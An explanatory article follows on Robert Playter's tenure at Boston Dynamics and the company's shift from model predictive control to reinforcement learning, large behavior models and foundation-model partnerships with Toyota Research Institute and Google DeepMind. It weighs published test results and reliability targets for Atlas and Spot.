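# Robert Playter on AI, robot learning and foundation models for robotics

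## Who is Robert Playter, and how did his company's robots begin to learn?

Robert Playter is an aeronautical engineer who led Boston Dynamics, the American maker of walking robots, as chief executive from 2019 until February 2026. He took his doctorate at the Leg Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Marc Raibert was building machines that hopped and balanced. A gymnast himself, Playter wrote his thesis on robot gymnastics. In *Robert Playter*, an April 2023 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman credited him with programming the first three-dimensional somersault by a two-legged robot. Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992. According to Wessling (2026), in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*, Playter joined in 1994, rose to chief operating officer and succeeded Raibert in the autumn of 2019, with the job of turning a research laboratory into a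 business. His last day was 27 February 2026. Amanda McMaster, the finance chief, stood in for him, and Rohit Prasad took over on 7 October 2026.

Under Playter, the company brought three robots to market: Spot, a four-legged inspection robot; Stretch, which moves boxes in warehouses; and an electric version of Atlas, its humanoid. For most of his career, engineers worked out by hand how robots like these should move. By the time he left, neural networks trained in simulation or on human demonstrations produced much of Atlas's behavior.

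### Control by prediction

A legged robot can push against the world only through the parts that touch it, usually its feet, so it can't push its body in just any direction. Engineers call such a machine underactuated. Raibert simplified the problem by starting with a pogo stick, a mass bouncing on a spring, because a one-legged hopper still has to balance and its equations are short.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Playter described how the company carried this habit over to humanoids. Engineers modeled a complicated body as a smaller system that the computers of the day could handle in real time. He gave the straight leg as an example of what these simplified models often left out. A fully extended knee can bend only one way, which complicates the calculation of forces at the joint. An early humanoid of about 2008, the prototype for a robot named Petman, already landed on its heel, but Playter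 said he did not see the natural walk he wanted until about 2022, on Atlas. By then the team could include the robot's full physics in its calculations.

Model predictive control is the method that puts this physics to work while the robot moves. Its model is a set of equations that takes the robot's present state (the position and speed of its body and joints) and a motor command, and returns the state that follows. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* sets out the idea for Atlas, and the usual form of the method runs in a loop:

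1. Sensors measure the robot's present state.
2. The controller uses the model to predict where different sequences of commands would lead over the next second or so.
3. An optimiser finds the sequence that best serves the task without breaking a limit, such as the strength of a motor.
4. The robot carries out the first part of that sequence, and the loop starts again from a fresh measurement.

If x is the state, u the command and f the model, the optimiser picks u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on to minimise a total penalty, subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) at every step. The penalty might be for a tilting torso or a misplaced foot. A crude model misses details that matter, while a detailed one may be too slow to compute before the next command is due.

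Playter gave rough figures for how fast a robot's control loops must run. At each joint, a loop running about 1,000 times a second measures position or force and corrects the motor. A second loop, about ten times slower, handles the motion and physics of the whole body. A third, slower still, brings in vision and other perception.

The repetition matters as much as the prediction. Playter recalled a robot at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a Pentagon research agency contest for which his company supplied Atlas robots to teams. The robot reached for a door handle and, he thought, missed it. It then turned its hand as if the handle were there, met no resistance and fell over from the force of its own movement. A controller that compares the expected force with the measured one may be able to replan before the robot falls.

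Somersaults make the point with simple arithmetic. Once a robot leaves the ground, nothing outside it can apply a twist, so its angular momentum stays fixed until it lands. Angular momentum is the moment of inertia (how far the mass sits from the axis of rotation) multiplied by the speed of rotation. Therefore:

rotation = angular momentum × flight time / moment of inertia

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Atlas. Suppose a backflip lasts 0.8 seconds. To turn a full 360 degrees, the robot must rotate at an average of 450 degrees a second. If it takes off with 5% too little angular momentum, it rotates at 427.5 degrees a second and has turned only 342 degrees when it lands. The push-off fixes its angular momentum and flight time, but it can still rotate faster by pulling in its arms and legs. If this reduces its moment of inertia by 5%, its speed returns to 450 degrees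 a second and it completes the full turn.

That assumes the correction starts at once. If the robot holds its original shape for the first 0.4 seconds, it has turned 171 degrees and has 189 left to turn in the next 0.4 seconds. It must then rotate at 472.5 degrees a second, which requires cutting its inertia by about 9.5%, nearly double the cut needed with an immediate correction. At 100 cycles a second, the body controller would have had 40 chances to detect the error in those first 0.4 seconds.

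Playter described the same process. He said the controller projects about a second ahead, tests how a slightly different arm movement would change the landing, and adjusts in the air. For the company's first somersaults, people had changed the paths of the arms and legs by trial and error, and he used to suggest changes based on his own gymnastics. "Frankly, they don't need that anymore," he said.

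For the older Atlas's vaults and flips, engineers still designed a template motion in advance with an optimisation program, and one general controller adapted it as the robot moved, according to The Robot Report, a robotics trade publication. Playter said in 2023 that a new behaviour had once taken six months to develop, but some in the latest Atlas video had taken days. He credited better tools, chiefly optimisation and "sometimes learning techniques". So a good part of the speed-up that people now associate with machine learning came before learning took over much of the work on Atlas.

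According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, a technical post about Spot, model predictive control works well only when the model behaves like the real machine and engineers can express the situation and the goal as objectives and constraints. It is also easy to debug, since engineers can inspect what the controller predicted. But a patch of oil on the floor or a heavy load shifting in the robot's arms can make the robot behave differently from the model.

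### Learning by trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning does the search ahead of time. It produces a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The policy here is a neural network, and at first it moves the robot badly. A program runs it on a simulated robot, scores each moment (high for staying on course, low for falling) and adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher total scores more likely. After enough rounds, the engineers stop adjusting the network and load it onto the real robot.

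Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem many times a second while the robot moves. Reinforcement learning does nearly all of that work beforehand, so the robot only has to evaluate the trained network, which is quick. Both methods use a physical model, which is in the controller for model predictive control and in the simulator for reinforcement learning.

Friction, electronic delays and sensor noise on a real robot always differ a little from their simulated values, and a policy can come to depend on the simulated ones. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics from run to run, with a slippery floor in one and a weak motor in the next. No single set of movements scores well in all the runs, so training favours policies that react to readings from the joint sensors.

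Boston Dynamics had a head start in simulation, partly because Playter had led the development of its simulation software. For its first ten years or so the firm was, in his words, "a simulation company" rather than a robotics one. He said the team had paid special attention to the contact between foot and ground, which commercial tools handled poorly, and he considered it a milestone when engineers could run the same code in simulation and on the robot. The company also had a practical reason to rely on simulation, since in 2023 about 40 developers were sharing four modern Atlas robots.

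In that long interview, Playter spent little more than a minute on reinforcement learning. He said the company was already using it for locomotion and manipulation, and that it would let people add new behaviours to a robot quickly. He suggested that people outside the company might one day do this too, but "right now, that's all internal to us," because the work still required a deep understanding of robot control. He gave no figures and no example of a learned skill.

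The part about outsiders began to come true within about a year. In 2024 the company released a Reinforcement Learning Researcher Kit for Spot, which lets users train new ways of moving. Boston Dynamics (2025) reported that Spot had reached a record 5.2 metres a second (11.5 miles an hour) with the kit. This is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can run the real robot at high speed, but weaker evidence about daily work, where customers care more about avoiding falls than about top speed.

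The company had developed the kit with the Robotics and AI Institute, a research laboratory directed by Raibert and funded by Hyundai, which also owns Boston Dynamics. In 2023 Playter had said that his company would work on problems it could solve within about five years, and the institute on more distant ones. In February 2025 the two organisations announced a partnership on a nearer-term problem, building a shared system for training the electric Atlas by reinforcement learning. They wanted agile movements learned in simulation to work on the physical robot. They also wanted Atlas to walk while handling things such as doors and levers, and to use its whole body in contact with heavy objects. Raibert spoke of advances in reinforcement learning, while Playter emphasised usefulness, saying that humanoids "must be flexible enough to work in many different kinds of environments".

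By March 2025 Atlas could already crawl, roll and turn cartwheels, and it attempted a breakdance move, as heise online's *Humanoid robot Atlas moves more and more like a human being* described. RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) describes the method. Engineers recorded human movement, fitted it to Atlas's differently proportioned body and trained a policy to follow the adapted movement. Training for each manoeuvre took about 150 million simulator runs, and the policy then worked on the real robot with no further training.

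In January 2026, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed a version of this during a visit to the company. The correspondent, Bill Whitaker, did jumping jacks in a motion-capture suit. More than 4,000 simulated Atlases then practised the movement for six hours on slippery floors and slopes and with stiff joints, according to The American Bazaar. The Robot Report gave nearly the same figures. CBS News' companion article, *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*, covers training by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot directly, but has no figure for the simulated run. If the simulation ran in real time, 4,000 robots would have practised for a total of 24,000 hours, or almost three years. Simulators often run faster, so the true total may be larger.

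Lifting a refrigerator is closer to paid work than doing jumping jacks, which require contact only with the floor. In May 2026, Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot* covered a demonstration in which Atlas squatted, picked up a mini-fridge and carried it to an engineer. In *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi explained how they had trained the robot.

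The engineers began with a simple animation of the lift. The score rewarded the policy for staying close to the animation and keeping the fridge in the same position and orientation in the grippers. During training, the simulator pushed and pulled at the robot and fridge, and varied the fridge's weight, the floor's friction and the motors' strength. Atlas practised for millions of simulated hours on graphics processors (a million hours is about 114 years). The engineers then tried the policy on the real robot, collected data and adjusted the training.

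In simulation, the load ranged from 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms), but the real Atlas moved a fridge weighing more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms), with loose objects from the laboratory sliding around inside. The policy relied little on cameras and adapted through proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions and forces.

Three years earlier, when Atlas was throwing a tool bag up to a scaffold, Playter said the robot needed an estimate of a heavy object's weight beforehand so that the controller could include it in the model and plan the balance of body and load together. With the fridge, the policy inferred the relevant properties of the load during the lift. This looks like a real gain, as one would expect where an accurate model is hard to write in advance. The size of the gain is harder to judge. Rodriguez and his colleagues wrote that Atlas came to perform the move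 "very consistently", but they gave no count of attempts or failures and did not run the older method on the same fridge.

### Did learning replace the models?

The common account of these years, that learned behaviour simply replaced engineers' equations, leaves out a lot of what runs on the robot. People close to the work sometimes encourage that account. Scott Kuindersma, the company's head of robotics research, told *60 Minutes* that programming the robots was now "more about teaching, and demonstrations, and machine learning than manual programming". He was probably right about how engineers spend their days.

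An experiment from November 2026 shows why. Andy Wu, a controls engineer on Atlas, replaced the robot's feet with wheels. The hardware change was small, just an adapter that mounts an ordinary scooter rim on the existing ankle motor. Wu trained the robot in a simulator, where he treated each wheel as an ankle that can spin endlessly. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reported that the real Atlas landed a full spinning jump on its first attempt and balanced on one wheel. Wu said he was "pleasantly surprised" that the robot had learned to roll on its wheels during a sideways dash, which suggests that nobody had designed that movement.

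Yet the controller was a hybrid, according to The Robot Report, as quoted in Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026). Classical, model-based motor control gave the robot its basic stability, and reinforcement learning across the whole body let it react to disturbances. The combination was reportedly more agile than either method alone.

That last ranking rests on a video and the judgement of the people who made it, because neither article includes a trial of each method by itself. Neither article identifies the classical part as model predictive control, and it may have been something simpler at the motor level. The wheeled Atlas is a research platform that the company does not plan to sell, and Wu has yet to study how the policy responds when a motor fails, which directly affects safety. The experiment does show that in late 2026, with learning well advanced, the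 company's engineers still chose to keep model-based control underneath it.

The company had built a robot on wheeled legs before. Handle, a warehouse machine with a long arm and a counterweight for a tail, balanced using momentum-control equations the engineers had developed on Atlas. Playter called it beautiful, but it moved boxes too slowly and the company dropped it in favour of Stretch. "I think we'll come back to that machine eventually," he said in 2023. The wheeled Atlas revives the idea in a way, but this time an engineer could swap the feet in an existing simulation and leave much of the movement to training.

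Models also still play a part in the robot's design. The new Atlas uses only two types of motor unit throughout its body. Rodriguez and colleagues said this was partly to reduce cost and partly to improve accuracy, because such a robot is much easier to represent in a simulator. They credited the close match between the simulated and real robot for much of the speed of their work. When discussing the fridge lift, Boston Dynamics also spoke of a breakthrough in both "reinforcement learning and controls systems".

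Model predictive control also helps teach the robot. To train Atlas on tasks for its hands, the company records a person steering it through virtual reality gear, then trains a network to reproduce the recordings. The large behavior model it developed with Toyota Research Institute learns this way. According to The Robot Report, the operator has help from Atlas's model predictive controller, which works with the virtual reality interface for anything from finger movements to whole-body reaching and walking. The older method therefore partly produces the demonstrations that the network learns from.

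## What did the partnership with Toyota Research Institute set out to do, and what did it show?

When Boston Dynamics unveiled the electric Atlas in April 2024, Playter said in IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas* that the company had learned how to make a robot balance, move around and keep its footing while holding something. He said it had yet to show that a humanoid could pick up "any one of a thousand different parts" and handle each one sensibly. He saw promise there, and expected AI to be "one of the tools" that would help.

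This mattered because Atlas had to be good at several jobs. Playter doubted that many single, repetitive jobs would justify such a complex machine. He had in mind heavy, awkwardly shaped factory parts, and engineers could hardly write a separate program for each.

On 16 October 2024, Playter's company, Boston Dynamics, announced a research partnership with Toyota Research Institute, which Toyota had set up in 2016. The match was slightly odd because Boston Dynamics' owner, Hyundai, competes with Toyota. According to Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the company contributed Atlas and the software that controls its whole body. The institute contributed its large behavior models and its experience in computer vision and in training language models. Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics and Russ Tedrake of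 the institute led the project together.

The partners planned to have people steer Atlas through many tasks, train models on the recordings, and test whether a large pretrained model helps a robot learn new skills quickly. They also wanted to study how to train humanoids, how a model could use sensing across the whole body, how people and humanoids interact, and how to make a safety case for the new abilities. Playter spoke in general terms of speeding up "the development of general-purpose humanoids" and building "useful robots that solve real-world problems", and set no date or measure of success.

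### From demonstrations to movement

A large behavior model is one policy trained on demonstrations of many physical tasks. It learns by imitation, so nobody writes a score for good outcomes, as engineers do in reinforcement learning. The work goes roughly like this:

1. An operator teleoperates the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, with the objects in different places. A computer records the camera images, the robot's position and the operator's commands.
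2. The team attaches a written instruction to each recording, such as a request to put a kiwi in the centre of the table.
3. Engineers pool the recordings from hundreds of tasks. They train one network to take the images, position readings and instruction at a given moment and predict what the operator did next. This stage is pretraining.
4. For a new task, they record more demonstrations and continue training on those alone. This is fine-tuning.

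One difficulty with step 3 is that people do the same thing in different ways. If half the operators reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, a network that learns the average will send the hand straight into the cup.

The institute's models avoid this by using diffusion, a method from image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to a recorded sequence of movements, and the network learns to predict the noise. On the robot, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the images and the instruction at each step, until a plausible sequence of movements remains.

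Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, is easier to follow in numbers. Call the demonstrated movement A and the noise ε. The program mixes them as

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all movement). The network sees the mixture and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. Say the operator moved the hand 10 centimetres to the right and the noise happens to be −2. Halfway along, the mixture is 4, and the correct prediction is 12. A robot that starts from −2 and follows this prediction in four equal steps of 3 arrives at 10.

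Now suppose the other half of the operators moved 10 centimetres to the left. At first the network has no basis for choosing a direction. But once the number has drifted a little to the right, it more likely came from a rightward demonstration, so the network pushes it further right. The hand therefore ends up near one of the two demonstrated paths and rarely in the middle.

The institute's 2025 model predicts 1.6 seconds of movement for two arms at a time, as 16 steps made up of 320 numbers. The robot carries out the first half, then the model predicts again from new images. Model predictive control replans in the same way, but the network works without equations of motion and can only produce movements like those in its training data.

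### Testing the models at a table

Policies that learn a single task by imitation tend to be brittle, and a new object or different lighting can make them fail. The case for large behavior models is that training on many tasks reduces this brittleness. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually careful test of that claim. The study used two robot arms fixed at a table, so its results don't apply to walking or balance.

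The team pretrained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. About 1,150 hours came from public collections, and the institute had gathered the other 545 itself across 532 tasks, mostly by teleoperating real robots. For comparison, the team also trained networks of the same kind from scratch, each on a single task.

The team then ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, the team ran the policies in random order, and the person watching the robot did not know which policy was in control. Before each run, the operator matched a live camera image to a picture of the intended starting layout, so that every policy started from nearly the same scene. The researchers made the tasks hard enough that they expected success about half the time, because a test that every policy passes can't show which is better. The comparisons between policies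 are therefore more informative than the raw success rates.

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning gave better results overall. With 49 demonstrations of the kiwi task, a policy trained from scratch succeeded in 44% of real trials and the fine-tuned model in 82%. With 490 demonstrations of turning a mug the right way up, the policy trained from scratch succeeded in 84% and the fine-tuned model in 88%. Two tasks are too few to prove a pattern, but it makes sense that pretraining helps most when examples of the task are scarce.

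The advantage also grew when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the researchers altered things like lighting, textures and camera positions. That matters for factories, where the light and clutter won't stay as they were during training.

For new tasks, the team found that fine-tuning a pretrained model could match training from scratch with three to five times less data. One such task was setting a breakfast tray, which involves sliding open a cabinet, placing cups upright and pouring cereal. A policy trained from scratch on all 229 demonstrations never completed the task. A pretrained model fine-tuned on about 34 of them (15%) got further on average.

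Elsewhere the gain was small or absent. On five long, unfamiliar tasks with real robots, the fine-tuned model completed significantly more of the steps in four, but finished the whole task significantly more often in only two. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 33.5% of runs, compared with 68.5% for the policy trained from scratch. In 89 of the fine-tuned model's 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position.

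Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model could do many tasks, but it did not consistently beat the single-task policies, and it scored only 20% on the real kiwi task. This was disappointing for anyone hoping for a robot that needs no further teaching. Sometimes the model did the wrong task, which Barreiros and colleagues attributed partly to the small network that processed the instructions. After the trials, they also found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data wrongly. In a smaller rerun in simulation, the error appeared to have reduced performance only slightly under normal conditions and somewhat more under changed ones.

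So the study supports half of what Playter needed in 2024. It shows that each new task can be made easier to teach, which is valuable if a factory has hundreds of them, but it doesn't show that a robot can handle arbitrary new parts.

Playter spoke at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2025. According to Web Summit's *Redefining robotics with Boston Dynamics*, he cited the institute's apple-cutting robot as an example of the dexterity that teleoperation and learned policies make possible. That page is an AI-written summary of an automatic transcript, so it is a reasonable guide to what he discussed but not to his wording.

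Apple slicing was a hard task and the longest in the 2025 study. The robot has to core the apple, take a knife from its sheath, cut the apple in half, slice one of the halves, then wipe the knife, sheathe it and put it away. The fine-tuned model got at least part of the way in every trial, while the policy trained from scratch sometimes achieved nothing. This is good evidence of dexterity but weaker evidence of quick teaching, because the team recorded 496 demonstrations for this task alone. A run can last three minutes, and if every demonstration had taken that long, people would have spent nearly 25 hours steering the arms.

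In an interview with Davies and Kroet (2025) at the conference, published as *Robots could reach our homes within 10 years, says Boston Dynamics CEO*, Playter called walking "the easy step" after 20 years of work on it, and put dexterous handling among "the hard stuff" still to come. He also said that "none of this could have been possible without AI". In April 2024 he had treated AI as one tool among several, so his estimate of it had clearly risen.

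### What other kinds of data can add

The trouble with instructions led to a follow-up study. Robot recordings are slow and expensive to make, while the internet is full of captioned pictures and videos of people using their hands. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these extra sources help a robot. Most of the team worked at the institute.

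The researchers built vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot movements. Each combined PaliGemma 2, a Google model of about three billion parameters that connects images with text, with a flow-matching network that produces the movements. They trained 89 policies on different mixtures drawn from about 4,000 hours of robot and human activity and 50 million image-and-text samples. They compared the policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials, again using two robot arms at a table.

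Three kinds of additional training data helped policies cope better with changed surroundings, new tasks and unfamiliar wording: questions and answers about images, written descriptions of what robots and people were doing in recordings, and data from other types of robot. In one test, the robot had to work out that "the handle with soft bristles" meant a brush. Other tests used 52 objects that were missing from the robot's own training data. With all the useful sources combined, the model succeeded in 72.6% of simulated trials on new tasks, which the researchers report as a 36.4% improvement over training on the institute's robot data alone.

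Several popular techniques had limited or no benefit. Converting robot movements into codes resembling words did not help significantly, and one version made new tasks harder. Codes extracted from videos of people helped only when robot data was scarce. Having the model write out its reasoning before acting did not improve performance in simulation.

The extra data made no significant difference on tasks the robot had already been trained on. More pictures and text may help it recognise an unfamiliar part, but there is no sign that they make its grip on a familiar one more reliable. The "new" tasks were also only moderately new. In the simulated ones, the objects and surroundings had appeared in training, and only the skill or combination was new, such as putting object A where the training recordings had always put object B.

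For longer jobs, such as packing a string bag or putting away dishes, the team still fine-tuned with 200 demonstrations per task. The model with the extra data then completed more of the steps, on average, than one pretrained only on the institute's robot data. This comes closer to Playter's thousand parts than the 2025 study did, but the objects fit on a table, and a factory robot must also carry its load across the floor.

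### Atlas sorts the parts

In August 2025, the two companies showed a large behavior model running on a legged robot. In the main demonstration, Atlas cleared a cart of parts for Spot, a robot dog. It folded the legs and put them on a shelf, pulled out a low bin and placed face plates inside, then turned round and moved handfuls of other parts from a blue bin into a cart. As it worked, it stepped, squatted and set its feet wide to reach down.

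According to a technical post by Boston Dynamics, a single network of 450 million parameters handled the whole job, using the head cameras, the robot's sense of its own position and a written prompt. Its output covered the position of the hands, feet and torso, the rotation of the neck and the joints of the grippers. Engineers therefore did not need one program for walking and another for handling objects. But they supplied a separate prompt for each of the three stages, so the video is not evidence that the model could plan the sequence itself.

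The model predicted 48 instructions at a time, or 1.6 seconds of movement at 30 instructions per second, and Atlas usually carried out the first 24 before the model predicted again. Each predicted movement had a time attached, so engineers could play the sequence faster than the operator had performed it. They reported speeding Atlas up by 1.5 to 2 times without much effect on performance, though they published no figures.

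In the first version of the teleoperation system used to collect demonstrations, an operator in a virtual reality headset could move Atlas's arms and make it crouch, but could not make it step. The team then added trackers to the operator's feet so that the robot's stance followed the person's. Training also included data from simulation, the institute's tabletop arms and a test stand with only Atlas's upper body. On that stand, a single policy could tie rope, spread a tablecloth and handle a 22-pound (10-kilogram) car tyre.

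The researchers also interfered with the robot's work. Early versions of the model did not react usefully when a part fell on the floor or the lid of a bin closed. The team recorded people recovering from such mishaps and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. *Live podcast recording; Babbage, The Economist* (2025), another of Web Summit's AI-written summaries, describes Playter showing a video in which Atlas kept moving parts while a hockey stick shifted the bin. He presented this as a departure from robots that need perfect conditions.

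The learned policy specified where Atlas's hands, feet and torso should go, but it almost certainly did not control the motors directly. Something still had to turn those targets into forces at the joints and keep the robot from falling. Boston Dynamics stated that the policy used the same control interface as the teleoperation system, which relies on Atlas's model predictive controller. That controller was probably still running beneath the network and keeping Atlas balanced, although the company did not say so explicitly.

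The uncut video shows that the hardware can do the job, that one policy can coordinate hands and feet through several minutes of varied work, and that the robot can recover from at least the disturbances on film. The post contains no success rates, so it is unclear how often any of this happens. If each of the three stages worked 80% of the time, the full sequence would succeed in about 51% of attempts, far too low for a production line. A crew that filmed five attempts would still have a 97% chance of getting at least one perfect take.

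A video also can't show whether pretraining on many tasks made the difference, because there is no single-task policy to compare it with. Barreiros and colleagues warned on their study's project page that even 50 trials typically leave an uncertainty of 20 to 30 percentage points around a success rate. Boston Dynamics named confident measurement as a key to progress and said it tested its policies on dozens of tasks, but it didn't publish the results. The institute, by contrast, released trial-by-trial outcomes from its tabletop study in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026).

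This makes the companies' broader claims hard to check for Atlas. In their post, they wrote that "if you can demonstrate it, the robot can learn it". In the August announcement, Toyota Research Institute added that stronger models need fewer demonstrations to learn more robust behaviour. The tabletop trials support the second claim fairly well. They count against the first if "learn" means learning to do a task dependably, since some policies often failed after hundreds of demonstrations.

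It is unclear whether the partnership is still active in late 2026. The August 2025 demonstration appears to be its last joint result. The teams had planned to add touch sensing to control grip force better, to improve their models with reinforcement learning, and to use larger vision-language models for longer tasks that need reasoning. Boston Dynamics has since taken on Google DeepMind as a second partner for that last kind of work.

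## How much autonomy did Playter expect from foundation models, and when?

Boston Dynamics announced its partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 5 January 2026 at CES, the technology show in Las Vegas. Google had bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and sold it several years later. Boston Dynamics (2026) said the two teams would combine Atlas with Gemini Robotics, a family of foundation models (large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). The teams would start with industrial jobs in carmaking.

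In a television interview at the show, Playter said Boston Dynamics would keep "the motion control and the low-level stuff", while Gemini Robotics would orchestrate tasks that last minutes or longer. He said the partners would jointly develop and then sell the technology.

Playter expected robots to have a lot of autonomy, but he said they were "not so autonomous that they don't need to be managed", because people would still have to build, train and service them. eWeek reported his remarks in *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Humanoid Robot Enters the Factory Floor*.

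### How the system would sort car parts

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a network that connects pictures with text. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots so that it can also output movements. Google's RT-2, from 2023, did this by treating movements as words. It divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave every step a code. If a hand could move up to 10 centimetres in either direction, each step would be about 0.8 millimetres. Many newer models, including Toyota Research Institute's, instead generate movements by diffusion or flow matching.

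The network's training on pictures and text can help it recognise an unfamiliar part, but it plans long jobs poorly because it outputs only a short stretch of movement at a time. Many humanoids therefore use two models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). An "embodied reasoning" model produces a plan, and a vision-language-action model turns the plan into commands for the robot.

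Playter wanted Atlas to start with parts sequencing. Different cars follow one another down the same assembly line, so the parts have to reach the line in the same order as the cars. A two-level system might handle the job like this:

1. The factory's software sends an order: the next car needs a black roof rack from a certain shelf, in slot four of a cart.
2. The reasoning model uses the camera images to find the shelf and breaks the job into short instructions, such as "pick up the black rack".
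3. The vision-language-action model takes one instruction and the latest images, and outputs a second or so of movement for the hands, torso and feet.
4. Boston Dynamics' motion controller turns that movement into forces at the motors and keeps the robot upright.
5. The reasoning model checks a new image to see whether the rack is in slot four. If it isn't, the robot tries again or calls a person.

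This is a reconstruction, not a published design, but it fits what Aya Durbin, the company's director of product for Atlas, said in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas* (2026). She described a customer's system sending the robot instructions on which part to pick and where to put it. She also wanted Atlas to handle an empty shelf or a part without a barcode, and said the company would not hard-code any of its first applications.

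Step 5 can make the robot much more reliable without improving its movements. Suppose the robot places a part correctly 95% of the time, detects 90% of its mistakes and gets one more try at each mistake it detects. Out of 1,000 parts, it misplaces 50 at first. It overlooks five of those, retries the other 45 and fails again on about two. That leaves about seven errors instead of 50, as long as the failed attempts don't damage anything.

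Playter's division of the work leaves it unclear who is responsible for step 3. In the partnership announcement, Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour for Atlas, said the company wanted a partner to help it establish new vision-language-action models, so DeepMind's part evidently went beyond planning. Each partner is now working on what Playter had assigned to the other. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the new model controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips, while earlier ones controlled only the upper body, for work at a table. Rodriguez told Koetsier, in *Boston Dynamics*, that his own company had been investing heavily in reasoning.

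### What DeepMind's tests show

In DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics paper, from March 2025, the model succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight short tasks after no more than 100 demonstrations of each. It learned encouragingly fast, but was still far too unreliable for a factory.

The July 2026 success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 varied widely with the hand and the task. A pair of arms with two-fingered grippers succeeded in 89.6% of attempts at precise insertion, according to *Gemini Robotics 2*, an analysis of DeepMind's numbers by the software company eesel AI. A humanlike hand succeeded in 40% of attempts with a ziplock bag, and such hands averaged in the mid-forties across five tasks. DeepMind wrote that this kind of handling "remains challenging" and that its robots still needed to move faster.

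In November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) described the newest version as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) also lists faster learning. Playter had asked for reliability and fast learning in January. But a model that succeeds 89.6% of the time has to cut its failures about a hundredfold to reach his target of 99.9%, and one new version is unlikely to do that.

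The partnership's clearest published result so far is instrument reading. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) gave its reasoning model the ability to read complex gauges and sight glasses, a use it discovered by working with Boston Dynamics. This ability is useful for an inspection robot such as Spot but doesn't help Atlas put a part in a slot.

### A day or two, and 99.9%

Playter told Business Insider at CES that to work in factories, Atlas would have to learn a new task "in a day or two", because a factory has hundreds of tasks and they keep changing (*Boston Dynamics CEO says his humanoid robot will need to be able …*). He said it would also have to be 99.9% reliable. "The AI is not quite there yet, but it's very promising," he said.

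The first condition is easy to justify. If a factory has 300 tasks and each takes two days to teach, one training team needs 600 working days, or more than two years. If each task takes two weeks (ten working days), the team needs about 12 years, and many of the tasks will have changed by then.

The second is harder to interpret, because Playter did not say what the 99.9% is measured over. If he meant individual parts, a robot that handles 1,000 of them makes about one mistake, compared with 50 for a robot that is 95% reliable. If he meant single steps, a ten-step job succeeds about 99% of the time (0.999¹⁰), compared with 60% at 95% per step. If he meant the share of time the robot is in working order, 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

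Spot's record suggests how demanding this is. At a GlobalFoundries semiconductor plant in Singapore, two Spots carried out more than 90,000 inspections between April and November 2026 with a mission success rate of 99%, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). One mission may include many inspections, so the success rate for a single inspection could be higher. Still, Spot is a mature product that mostly walks around and takes readings, and its missions there failed ten times as often as Playter's figure would allow.

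His two conditions are also hard to meet together, since it takes a long time to show that a robot is 99.9% reliable. Even if the robot never fails, it needs about 3,000 attempts for its engineers to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. At one attempt a minute, that is 50 hours, so testing alone would take one robot the whole "day or two". Ten robots could do it in five hours. In its January release on the new Atlas, Boston Dynamics (2026) said that once one robot has learned a task, the whole fleet can be given that ability immediately, which would make it worth using several robots for the test.

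### Can a robot learn whatever a person can steer it through?

Playter's confidence rested largely on teleoperation. If a person can steer a robot through a factory task, he said in the television interview, "you can pretty much get an autonomous policy doing that task." He said the company had already shown this multiple times. In *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid* (Crowe, 2026), Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, made a similar claim, but said that people must be able to demonstrate the task consistently and that robots still struggle with tasks that need sensors they don't have.

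The claim is plausible if it means the robot will sometimes complete the task, but the Toyota institute's breakfast-tray trials are evidence against it if it means the robot will complete it reliably.

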